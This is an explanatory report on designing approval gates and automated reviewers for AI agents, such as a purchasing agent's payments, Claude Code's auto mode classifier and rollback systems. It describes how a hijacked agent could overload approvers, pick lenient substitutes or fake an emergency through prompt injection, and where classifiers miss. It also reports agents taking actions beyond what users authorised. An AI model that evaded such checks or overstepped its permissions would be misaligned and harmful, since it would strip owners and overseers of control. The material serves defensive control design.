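A second approval can be worth its cost for large payments. Under the assumptions used earlier for the $500,000 payment, the first approver prevents an average loss of $1,625. A second approver who independently catches 65% of what the first misses prevents another $569, and asking them costs $50. With the same error rate and costs, a second approval costs more than it saves on payments below about $44,000. That calculation leaves out any losses from the delay, as well as the protection against a single dishonest approver or a thief with one stolen device, who could not release the money alone.

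### When nobody answers

Every gate needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. *SARC* describes a company that holds purchase orders of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes and refuses them if no decision arrives. The average wait is a poor guide to setting such a limit. In the queueing example, about 14% of requests would still be unanswered after ten minutes at the 2% rate, and about 72% at the 4.5% rate. Cancelling them would shorten the queue for the rest, but many legitimate orders would fail.

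Allowing the action after ten minutes without an answer would be worse. *SARC* points out that the gate would then stop working whenever the approver was busy. A hijacked agent could make the approver busy by sending more requests. A company has four safer options.

| Response | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action (fail-closed) | Payments, deletions, software releases | Urgent legitimate work fails |
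| Enter a safe holding state | Equipment and treatments that cannot simply stop | Experts must define the state in advance |
| Ask a substitute approver | Work that continues at night or during holidays | The substitute may know less |
| Allow an emergency override and review it later | Immediate danger to people or essential systems | People may treat ordinary delays as emergencies |

If nobody confirms a supplier payment, refusing it is usually right, since a late fee costs far less than sending $500,000 to a fraudster. Refusal is less suitable for a system that controls something physical. If an agent adjusts a patient's drug infusion and nobody confirms a change, stopping the drug could be as dangerous as making the change. Clinicians have to decide beforehand which dose is safe to continue, for how long, and whom the system should alert.

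A substitute keeps work moving when the usual approver is away. Under A2H, an agent can search a directory for someone with the right expertise who is marked as available. That works for technical questions, but for approvals the service should choose the substitute, because a hijacked agent would look for the most lenient person on the list. The substitute also needs their own enrolled device. Otherwise an approver, such as the finance director, will leave their own key for someone else to use.

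An emergency override lets a person on the spot do something that normally needs more authority. Many hospitals have a version called "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a restricted record in an emergency and explain why afterwards. For an agent's actions, the override should cover one named action, expire quickly and alert somebody else at once. A person has to invoke it by a physical act, because if the agent could declare an emergency itself, an attacker could trigger the override with a prompt injection that describes a false emergency.

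### Stopping an action and starting one

Waiting for a person can itself cause harm. Suppose a monitoring agent detects that the purchasing agent's account is copying customer files and tries to freeze the account. Kaul's list of actions to escalate includes security measures that could take a system offline, so the monitoring agent might have to wait for a person while the copying continues.

Let q be the chance that the alarm is genuine, h the damage per minute, W the wait in minutes and F the cost of a needless stop. Waiting for permission costs qhW on average, and stopping at once costs (1 − q)F. Freezing the account without asking is therefore cheaper when

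qhW > (1 − q)F.

In an invented example, an alarm that an account is under attack is right 10% of the time, an attack costs $10,000 a minute, and a needless freeze costs $2,000 in lost work. Waiting five minutes for a person to approve the freeze costs $5,000 on average, while freezing the account immediately costs $1,800. If the request sits in a queue for 30 minutes, the average cost of waiting rises to $30,000. No approver could have answered a request to stop the PocketOS deletion in time.

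Stopping an action should normally need less authority than starting one, because somebody can lift a mistaken freeze with only some work lost, while a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. Electricity grids follow a similar rule. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line automatically in a fraction of a second, but a person should decide when to restore power to a line that a repair crew may be touching.

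The rule depends on F being small. Disconnecting a whole hospital's network could cost far more than $2,000 and endanger patients, so by the same formula it would be better to ask a person first. A company should therefore let software, or any employee, make narrow, predefined stops, such as freezing one agent's credentials or holding its outgoing payments. Wider shutdowns need an on-duty operator. Turning off a log or an alarm should not count as a stop, because it removes a control and leaves the agent running.

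Making agents easy to stop also lets attackers disrupt the company, since they can repeatedly freeze an uncompromised agent with false alarms. The company can limit how often one source may trigger a stop and give restart requests priority in the approver's queue. Restarting should still require a fresh confirmation, because otherwise a hijacked agent could undo the freeze.

### What studies of security keys found

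Researchers have studied security keys and similar devices mainly as a way to log in. These studies provide evidence about carrying, losing and replacing a device, but none involved approving an AI agent's actions.

*Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?*, by Ghorbani Lyastani, Schilling and colleagues, reports a laboratory study of 94 people. Those who used a security key instead of a password were willing to accept it, but they worried about losing the key, about public computers where they could not plug it in, and about being unable to let a trusted person use their account. That last restriction is partly an advantage for an approval gate, but it means that a company needs to officially appoint substitute approvers.

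Results from daily use were less encouraging. In *You still use the password after all*, Farke, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) followed eight employees of a small German software company for four weeks. The employees could log in with a security key or a password, and they used the key for only 67 of 287 logins. Several said it was slower than letting the browser fill in the password, and some feared locking themselves out. Even people who liked the key took the faster route when it was available. The group was tiny and the study mostly covered a test server, but the behaviour is plausible.

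Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, analysed tens of millions of records from two public universities and found that people abandoned or failed more than 5% of two-step logins. Prapty and Tsudik found a failure rate of 4.35%. Dutson, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Punish all of us*, surveyed 4,275 people at Brigham Young University a year after it introduced phone confirmations, and about half had been locked out at least once. If approvals failed as often as the logins in the first two studies, an approver with 64 requests in an eight-hour day would have about three failures.

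### Lost devices and backup methods

A lost device causes a delay and then a security problem. Countersign makes the owner enrol a new device, but Breckenridge and colleagues point out that popular push-approval apps fall back on text messages, passcodes or a restored backup. These fallbacks may be acceptable for logins, where recovery matters a great deal, but an agent that can reach them can approve its own actions. Farke and colleagues similarly point out that keeping the password as a backup removes the protection that a security key was meant to add.

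The better backup is a second device that is as secure as the first, enrolled in advance and stored somewhere safe. If both are gone, the company can verify the person face to face before it enrols a replacement. That may take a day, and a substitute handles the requests in the meantime.

Enrolment needs this much care because anyone who can add a device can then approve whatever they like. *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, a 2026 USENIX study by Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, tested whether people could detect and remove a passkey that a simulated intruder had added to a Google, PayPal or LinkedIn account using a stolen password. The researchers asked 31 people to investigate and secure the accounts, and the participants carried out 59 investigations.

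Fully securing an account meant removing the intruder's passkey, changing the password and ending the intruder's sessions, and no participant did all three without help. Twenty participants needed help to identify the intruder's passkey. Some assumed that a new password would cancel it, and Google's security check-up, which many relied on, did not cover passkeys. Twenty-two participants also removed the legitimate passkey to be safe. At a company, that would leave the real approver unable to approve anything.

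The participants came from one US city, all had at least a bachelor's degree, and seven were volunteers or staff at a clinic that helps people investigate compromised accounts. They worked on unfamiliar test accounts, which may have made the task harder, but the researchers' hints made it easier. An approver whose device is missing should therefore not have to clean up the account alone. The company's security staff should revoke the old key, check for others, and require a second person's confirmation before adding a new one.

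### People the device does not suit

Some people cannot use the standard device. Fingerprint readers fail for people with worn or missing prints, and a small button is hard to press with a tremor. Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues cite a study of ten adults over 60 in which few adopted security keys, partly because the keys were too small to handle easily.

Blind approvers face a further problem because they rely on screen readers, which belong to the same family of accessibility tools that an agent can use to operate other apps. Countersign remains secure even if another program can read its screen, so in principle a screen reader could read out the request. But a compromised screen reader could read out a false request, so a blind approver may need a separate device with its own speech output.

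Requiring a phone excludes other people. The Android version of Countersign needs a certified phone with unmodified system software and recent security updates, which rules out many old phones. Some employees have no smartphone, and Reese and colleagues cite a survey in which some respondents disliked having to use their own phone for work. The company should offer a dedicated device at its own expense. Otherwise an employee could lose the authority to approve payments, and perhaps a promotion that depends on it, for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

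Travel also delays approvals. A phone needs a connection to receive the request, and Countersign on Android also has to reach Google's servers for every approval, so a director cannot approve anything on a flight or in a country that blocks Google. The Ledger version needs the manufacturer's certificate only during setup, but the request still has to reach the device. Naming a substitute approver before the trip is simpler than relaxing the confirmation requirement while the director is away.

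The equipment is affordable if the company gives it only to approvers. At an assumed $50 per key and two keys per person, equipping 20 approvers would cost $2,000, compared with $100,000 for 1,000 employees. Labour costs more than equipping the approvers. At the 2% rate, the single approver spends 3.2 hours of an eight-hour day on requests, which comes to about $80,000 over a 250-day working year at an assumed $100 an hour.

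### How delay weakens the gate

The people who wait for approvals often wouldn't bear the loss from a bad action. An engineer whose agent waits half an hour for each answer loses time every day, while a disastrous deletion may never happen. The engineer can end the waiting by giving the agent wider permissions or turning off the confirmation requirement, as many users of coding agents have done with their approval prompts.

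The temptation to remove the confirmation requirement grows faster than the number of requests. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes in its model that the cost of delay rises more and more steeply as the queue lengthens, because companies miss deadlines and lose customers. In the queueing example, waits are tolerable until the approver is busy about 80% of the time, and then they become very long. A company that adds one trigger for confirmation at a time may notice no problem until the last addition makes the waits unbearable, and employees may then remove all the triggers at once.

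A broad permission also covers the cases that confirmation was meant to catch. Suppose a manager tires of confirming routine invoices and lets the agent pay all existing suppliers without asking. Invoices no longer wait for the manager, but if a forged email then changes the bank account listed for Vendor X, the agent will pay the fraudster, because Vendor X is an existing supplier.

To prevent this, the company should measure waiting times and report them to whoever sets the triggers. That person can then add an approver or drop the least useful requests before employees start to bypass them. The service should also stop people who are waiting from changing the gate themselves.

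## What can take the place of a confirmation

An employee who bypasses a slow confirmation step does no harm if something better has replaced it. The main candidates are automated reviewers, rules written in advance, ways to undo actions, and hard limits on what an agent can reach. The differences that matter to a company are which bad actions each one stops and whether a person still has to answer requests.

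### How auto mode checks an action

The best-documented automated reviewer is Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order of checks:

1. If the user or the company has written a rule that covers the action, the rule normally decides. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would allow practically any command.
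2. The agent may read files and edit most files in its project folder without review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the action.

The classifier works mainly from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the designers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. They also removed tool output, because prompt injections arrive there. A fast first stage decides whether to allow or block each action and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the case. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%.

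When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen.

A user can lift some blocks, but not all, by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also doesn't answer for the user when a tool's developer has marked the tool as needing a person. A payment service could use that mark to have a person approve every payment, but the prompt would appear in the agent's own application, not on a trusted device.

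### What the evidence on auto mode supports

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

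Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. If its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have kept manual approval because Anthropic recommends it for such work. If the classifier wrongly classed an action as authorised, the grading model may have done the same. The comparison gives some support to auto mode, but not enough to conclude that it cuts serious harm by more than half.

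Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request did not cover overwriting the project's history. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the current miss rate may differ.

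Tests with deliberate attacks produced mixed results. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, looked for attacks that the classifier would miss, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models under auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points out that it missed 11% of the commands in the experiment with testers, and he wants more independent confirmation.

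Independent tests have been less favourable. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 software maintenance requests that deliberately left the limits of the task unclear. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave those requests to three coding agents in November. The agents' automated reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change.

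In one case, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's and the reviewing model approved. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger reviewing models did not reliably help. The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to act on, and had the reviewing models judge the same actions again.

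| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figure for Claude Code is higher than its original 54% because the reviewer's decisions varied from run to run. Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer sometimes approved an action it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that any damage would be small or reversible. When the agents themselves received the added sentence and started again, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

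These requests were unusually ambiguous, and the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a real user's would be. Even so, an automated reviewer can't enforce a limit that nobody has given it. It can take over most routine approvals, but people still have to supply the limits and decide the cases where a mistake would do serious damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how one customer does this. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when his work touches production systems and checks each tool call himself.

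### Rules written in advance

If reviewers fail because nobody stated the limits, people could write the limits down before the agent starts. Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant tested this with 113 participants. Of these, 34 approved or refused each action individually, and 35 first wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For the other 44, an automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones.

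The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of the unwanted actions. Their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with an automated reviewer (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

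Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions that they themselves had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

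"Ask" was a reasonable choice for someone who could not predict the day's events. A "never" rule on spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. But every attempt to read private information in the simulation was unwanted, so a "never" rule on that would have blocked nothing participants wanted, and 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

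The experiment used four very broad categories and invented data, so it doesn't show that all rules fail. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them. A company's security staff can write much narrower rules than these participants could, and can make them binding. Anthropic lets administrators write "deny" rules that block an action before it reaches the classifier, and nobody below them can override these rules. A limit typed into the conversation is weaker, because it can disappear when the agent condenses its memory, as Summer Yue's instruction did.

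A list of approved payees is a simple binding rule for a purchasing agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports its main drawback and main benefit. In 15 of the 22 test runs with false alarms, the user had named a recipient only in ordinary prose, which the list did not cover. In one of those runs, the agent had also tried to send money to a placeholder instead of an account number, and the check flagged it. Because the check did not involve interpreting the request, a plausible story could not lead to an exception.

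A rule can replace a person's confirmation only for actions it either allows or forbids. Any rule misses cases its writer did not foresee, and many systems handle these by asking the user. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), for example, limits an agent's permissions to a single task, such as a bank transfer, and refers anything outside them to the user.

### Undoing the action afterwards

If a company can reverse an action, it may not need to ask for confirmation first. Zhong and colleagues applied this idea in YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. The agent appears to be working on ordinary files, but YoloFS writes every change to separate storage and leaves the originals alone. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists what has changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if the result looks wrong. Only the user can make the changes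 permanent.

YoloFS still requires confirmation before the agent reads a protected file, because reading a secret such as a password can't be undone. If no one responds, it blocks the read.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command secretly destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script, for instance, copied the project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent accepted as normal. The originals were still in storage, so the user could have rejected the change.

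*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested YoloFS on 102 harder tasks of this type, and 35.3% ended in harm. The agent never reversed anything in 36 of the runs, and 33 of those ended badly. The test seems to leave out the user's final review, which YoloFS relies on to catch what the agent accepts. Even so, the results suggest that an agent is a poor judge of whether to undo a command it chose.

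Their own system, Caper, gives that decision to a separate reviewer. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and whether it tried to contact the outside world. The reviewer compares this record with the user's request. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier copy. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of a matching set of harmless ones. The check took about three seconds, much less than waiting for a person.

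Snapshots could have prevented many of the losses that agents have caused. In the public incidents Zhong and colleagues studied, where the outcome was known, 23% of victims lost everything affected and 17% lost part of it. But 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved leaked secrets, and restoring a file doesn't retrieve a password a stranger has copied. A company also can't take back an email a customer has read, a payment a fraudster has withdrawn, or a dose of medicine a patient has received. This is why Caper has to cut off the network during its trial runs, so a trial run of a bank transfer would either send the money or fail to test the transfer itself.

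For payments, the nearest equivalent to undo is a delay. A company could hold each payment for a day before releasing it, much as Railway now delays deletions for 48 hours. Whether this works depends on how soon someone would notice a mistake. A missing database stops an application within minutes, so its owner has time to cancel the deletion. A payment to the wrong account looks like any other until the real supplier complains, perhaps weeks later. If nobody checks during the delay, the payment goes out, whereas a fail-closed gate would have stopped it. Undo can therefore replace a person's confirmation for mistakes that people notice quickly. For other mistakes, somebody still has to check, although reviewing held payments once a day is less work than confirming each one.

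### Hard limits

A hard limit doesn't depend on anyone judging whether an action is right. If a service lets a purchasing agent spend at most $50,000 in any 24 hours, a hijacked agent can't spend more, however convincing its reasons. A credential that could only manage web domains would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible. An environment with no network connection can't leak files over the internet.

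Limits can apply to individual commands. In Claude Code's isolated environment, commands have no network access by default. The agent must list the outside addresses a command needs, the classifier reviews the list along with the command, and the software opens those addresses for that command alone. Willison responded to the auto mode results by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage. He worries that an attacker could hide harmful behaviour in an outside software package that the agent seems to have good reason to run, and he doubts that any version of auto mode would catch it.

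A limit doesn't prevent bad actions that fall within it, so an agent confined to one project can still delete that project. Tight limits also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues traced 41 of their 290 reports partly to isolated environments that didn't suit the work. When a blocked command fails, some coding tools offer to rerun it without protection, and repeated offers lead users to turn the protection off. A limit also has to apply to a command's effect rather than its wording, because there are many ways to delete a file and a filter that blocks one leaves the others available.

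Hard limits remove the need for confirmation when an agent never has a legitimate reason to take an action. A purchasing agent never needs to delete the company's ledger, so it should not have a credential that permits this. The $500,000 payment is harder to handle with a limit, because the company does want to make it. A cap low enough to prevent a disastrous payment would also stop this one, and somebody with authority would then have to lift the cap, which is itself a confirmation.

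### The payment with all the layers in place

Companies that use auto mode already combine it with other controls. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands and leave the rest to the classifier, Vorwerck reports. Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions and passes their tool calls through a separate filter. At Garner Health, the manager in charge of engineering systems set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vorwerck's article is Anthropic publicity, so the customers' praise is weak evidence, but the arrangements are sensible.

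The purchasing agent's payment service could similarly enforce limits of, say, $5,000 per payment and $50,000 in any 24 hours, and pay only accounts on an approved list that the agent cannot edit.

| What the agent tries to do | What decides | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and match it to an order | Standing permission | Nobody |
| Delete the ledger or switch off the log | The agent's credential does not allow it | Nobody |
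| Pay $1,000 to a listed supplier | The limits, then an automated reviewer; the payment waits until evening | Nobody, unless someone cancels it |
| Pay a small invoice after repeated blocks | An accounts clerk | The clerk, through an ordinary prompt |
| Pay a supplier whose bank account has changed | A clerk telephones the supplier on a known number, then the finance director decides | The clerk and the director |
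| Pay Vendor X $500,000 | The finance director | The director, on a trusted device |

If an attacker took over both the agent and the automated reviewer, the agent could still send no more than $50,000 a day without a confirmation, and only to listed suppliers. The attacker would gain little unless one of the listed accounts was theirs.

The automated reviewer also changes the cost rule, because it stops some wrong payments before anyone is asked. Under the earlier assumptions about large payments, asking the director is worthwhile above about $15,400 without a reviewer. If a reviewer first stops 83% of the wrong payments, as auto mode did with the 52 real cases, that threshold rises to about $90,000. Nobody has measured how well these reviewers judge supplier payments, so 83% is only an assumption. But a company with a good reviewer can raise the amount above which it asks the director and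 still have a person confirm the $500,000 payment.

### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

These figures assume that the director is as good at catching the errors the reviewer missed as at catching any others. Critics of automated review doubt that one model is an independent check on another, and a person may also struggle with the cases the software got wrong. The next table applies both possibilities to the $500,000 payment. In the last row, the director catches only 20% of the errors that get past the reviewer.

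| Checks on the payment | Share of wrong payments that get through | Average loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $2,500 |
| Automated reviewer only | 17% | $425 |
| Reviewer, then a director who catches 65% of what is left | 6% | $149 |
| Reviewer, then a director who catches 20% of what is left | 14% | $340 |

Even in the last row, asking the director prevents $85 of loss on average and costs $50, so it is still worthwhile, though not by much.

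There is good evidence that agents and reviewers miss the same things. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer, and Claude Code used two models from the same family. Choosing a different model has limited benefit. When the researchers had nine models judge the same actions under a common procedure, the models missed between 29% and 87% of the forbidden ones. The reviewers' main problem was a lack of information.

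Wu and colleagues found the same thing in another way. A standard command for rebuilding a program may delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because the detailed instructions are in a separate file. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart. With auto mode, 62.7% of their dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced its classifier with Caper's check, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, the figure fell to 6.9%.

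A person who read only the command would have the same blind spot, as the signers at Bybit did when they relied on a screen that showed false information. Shared blind spots are therefore mainly a reason to give the reviewer, human or not, information that the agent did not write. Sometimes only a person has that information. The finance director may have heard from Vendor X that the order is cancelled, and software can't check a fact that exists only in the director's memory. But the director could record the cancellation beforehand, as the users in Yang and colleagues' test could have stated whose files to delete. Asking a person at the last moment is most useful for facts that nobody thought to record.

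Deliberate attacks are a stronger reason to keep a person involved. An attacker can buy access to a commercial reviewer, try variations of an attack until one gets through, and then use it against every company that uses the same product. An agent might also take over the reviewer's server, but it could not press the finance director's key. A physical confirmation is therefore useful for the largest payments even if the director's judgement is no better than the reviewer's.

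### Who answers for the decision

A company that uses an automated reviewer still has someone responsible for what happens. Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, says of his work with auto mode, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." For routine payments, the person who set the limits and chose the reviewer can answer. Some people conclude that a person must approve every consequential action, because an automated reviewer cannot be dismissed, sued or questioned about its reasons. But a signature on each routine payment would add little, since it is not evidence that the signer paid attention.

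It makes more sense for a named person to sign each change to the limits, because each change affects every later payment. Responsibility is a better argument for individual approval of the payment to Vendor X, because the director can read the payee and the amount, check that they are right, and refuse.

In some cases the law requires a person to confirm. Where the EU's AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a face match, for example, software may screen the matches first, but it cannot count as one of the two.
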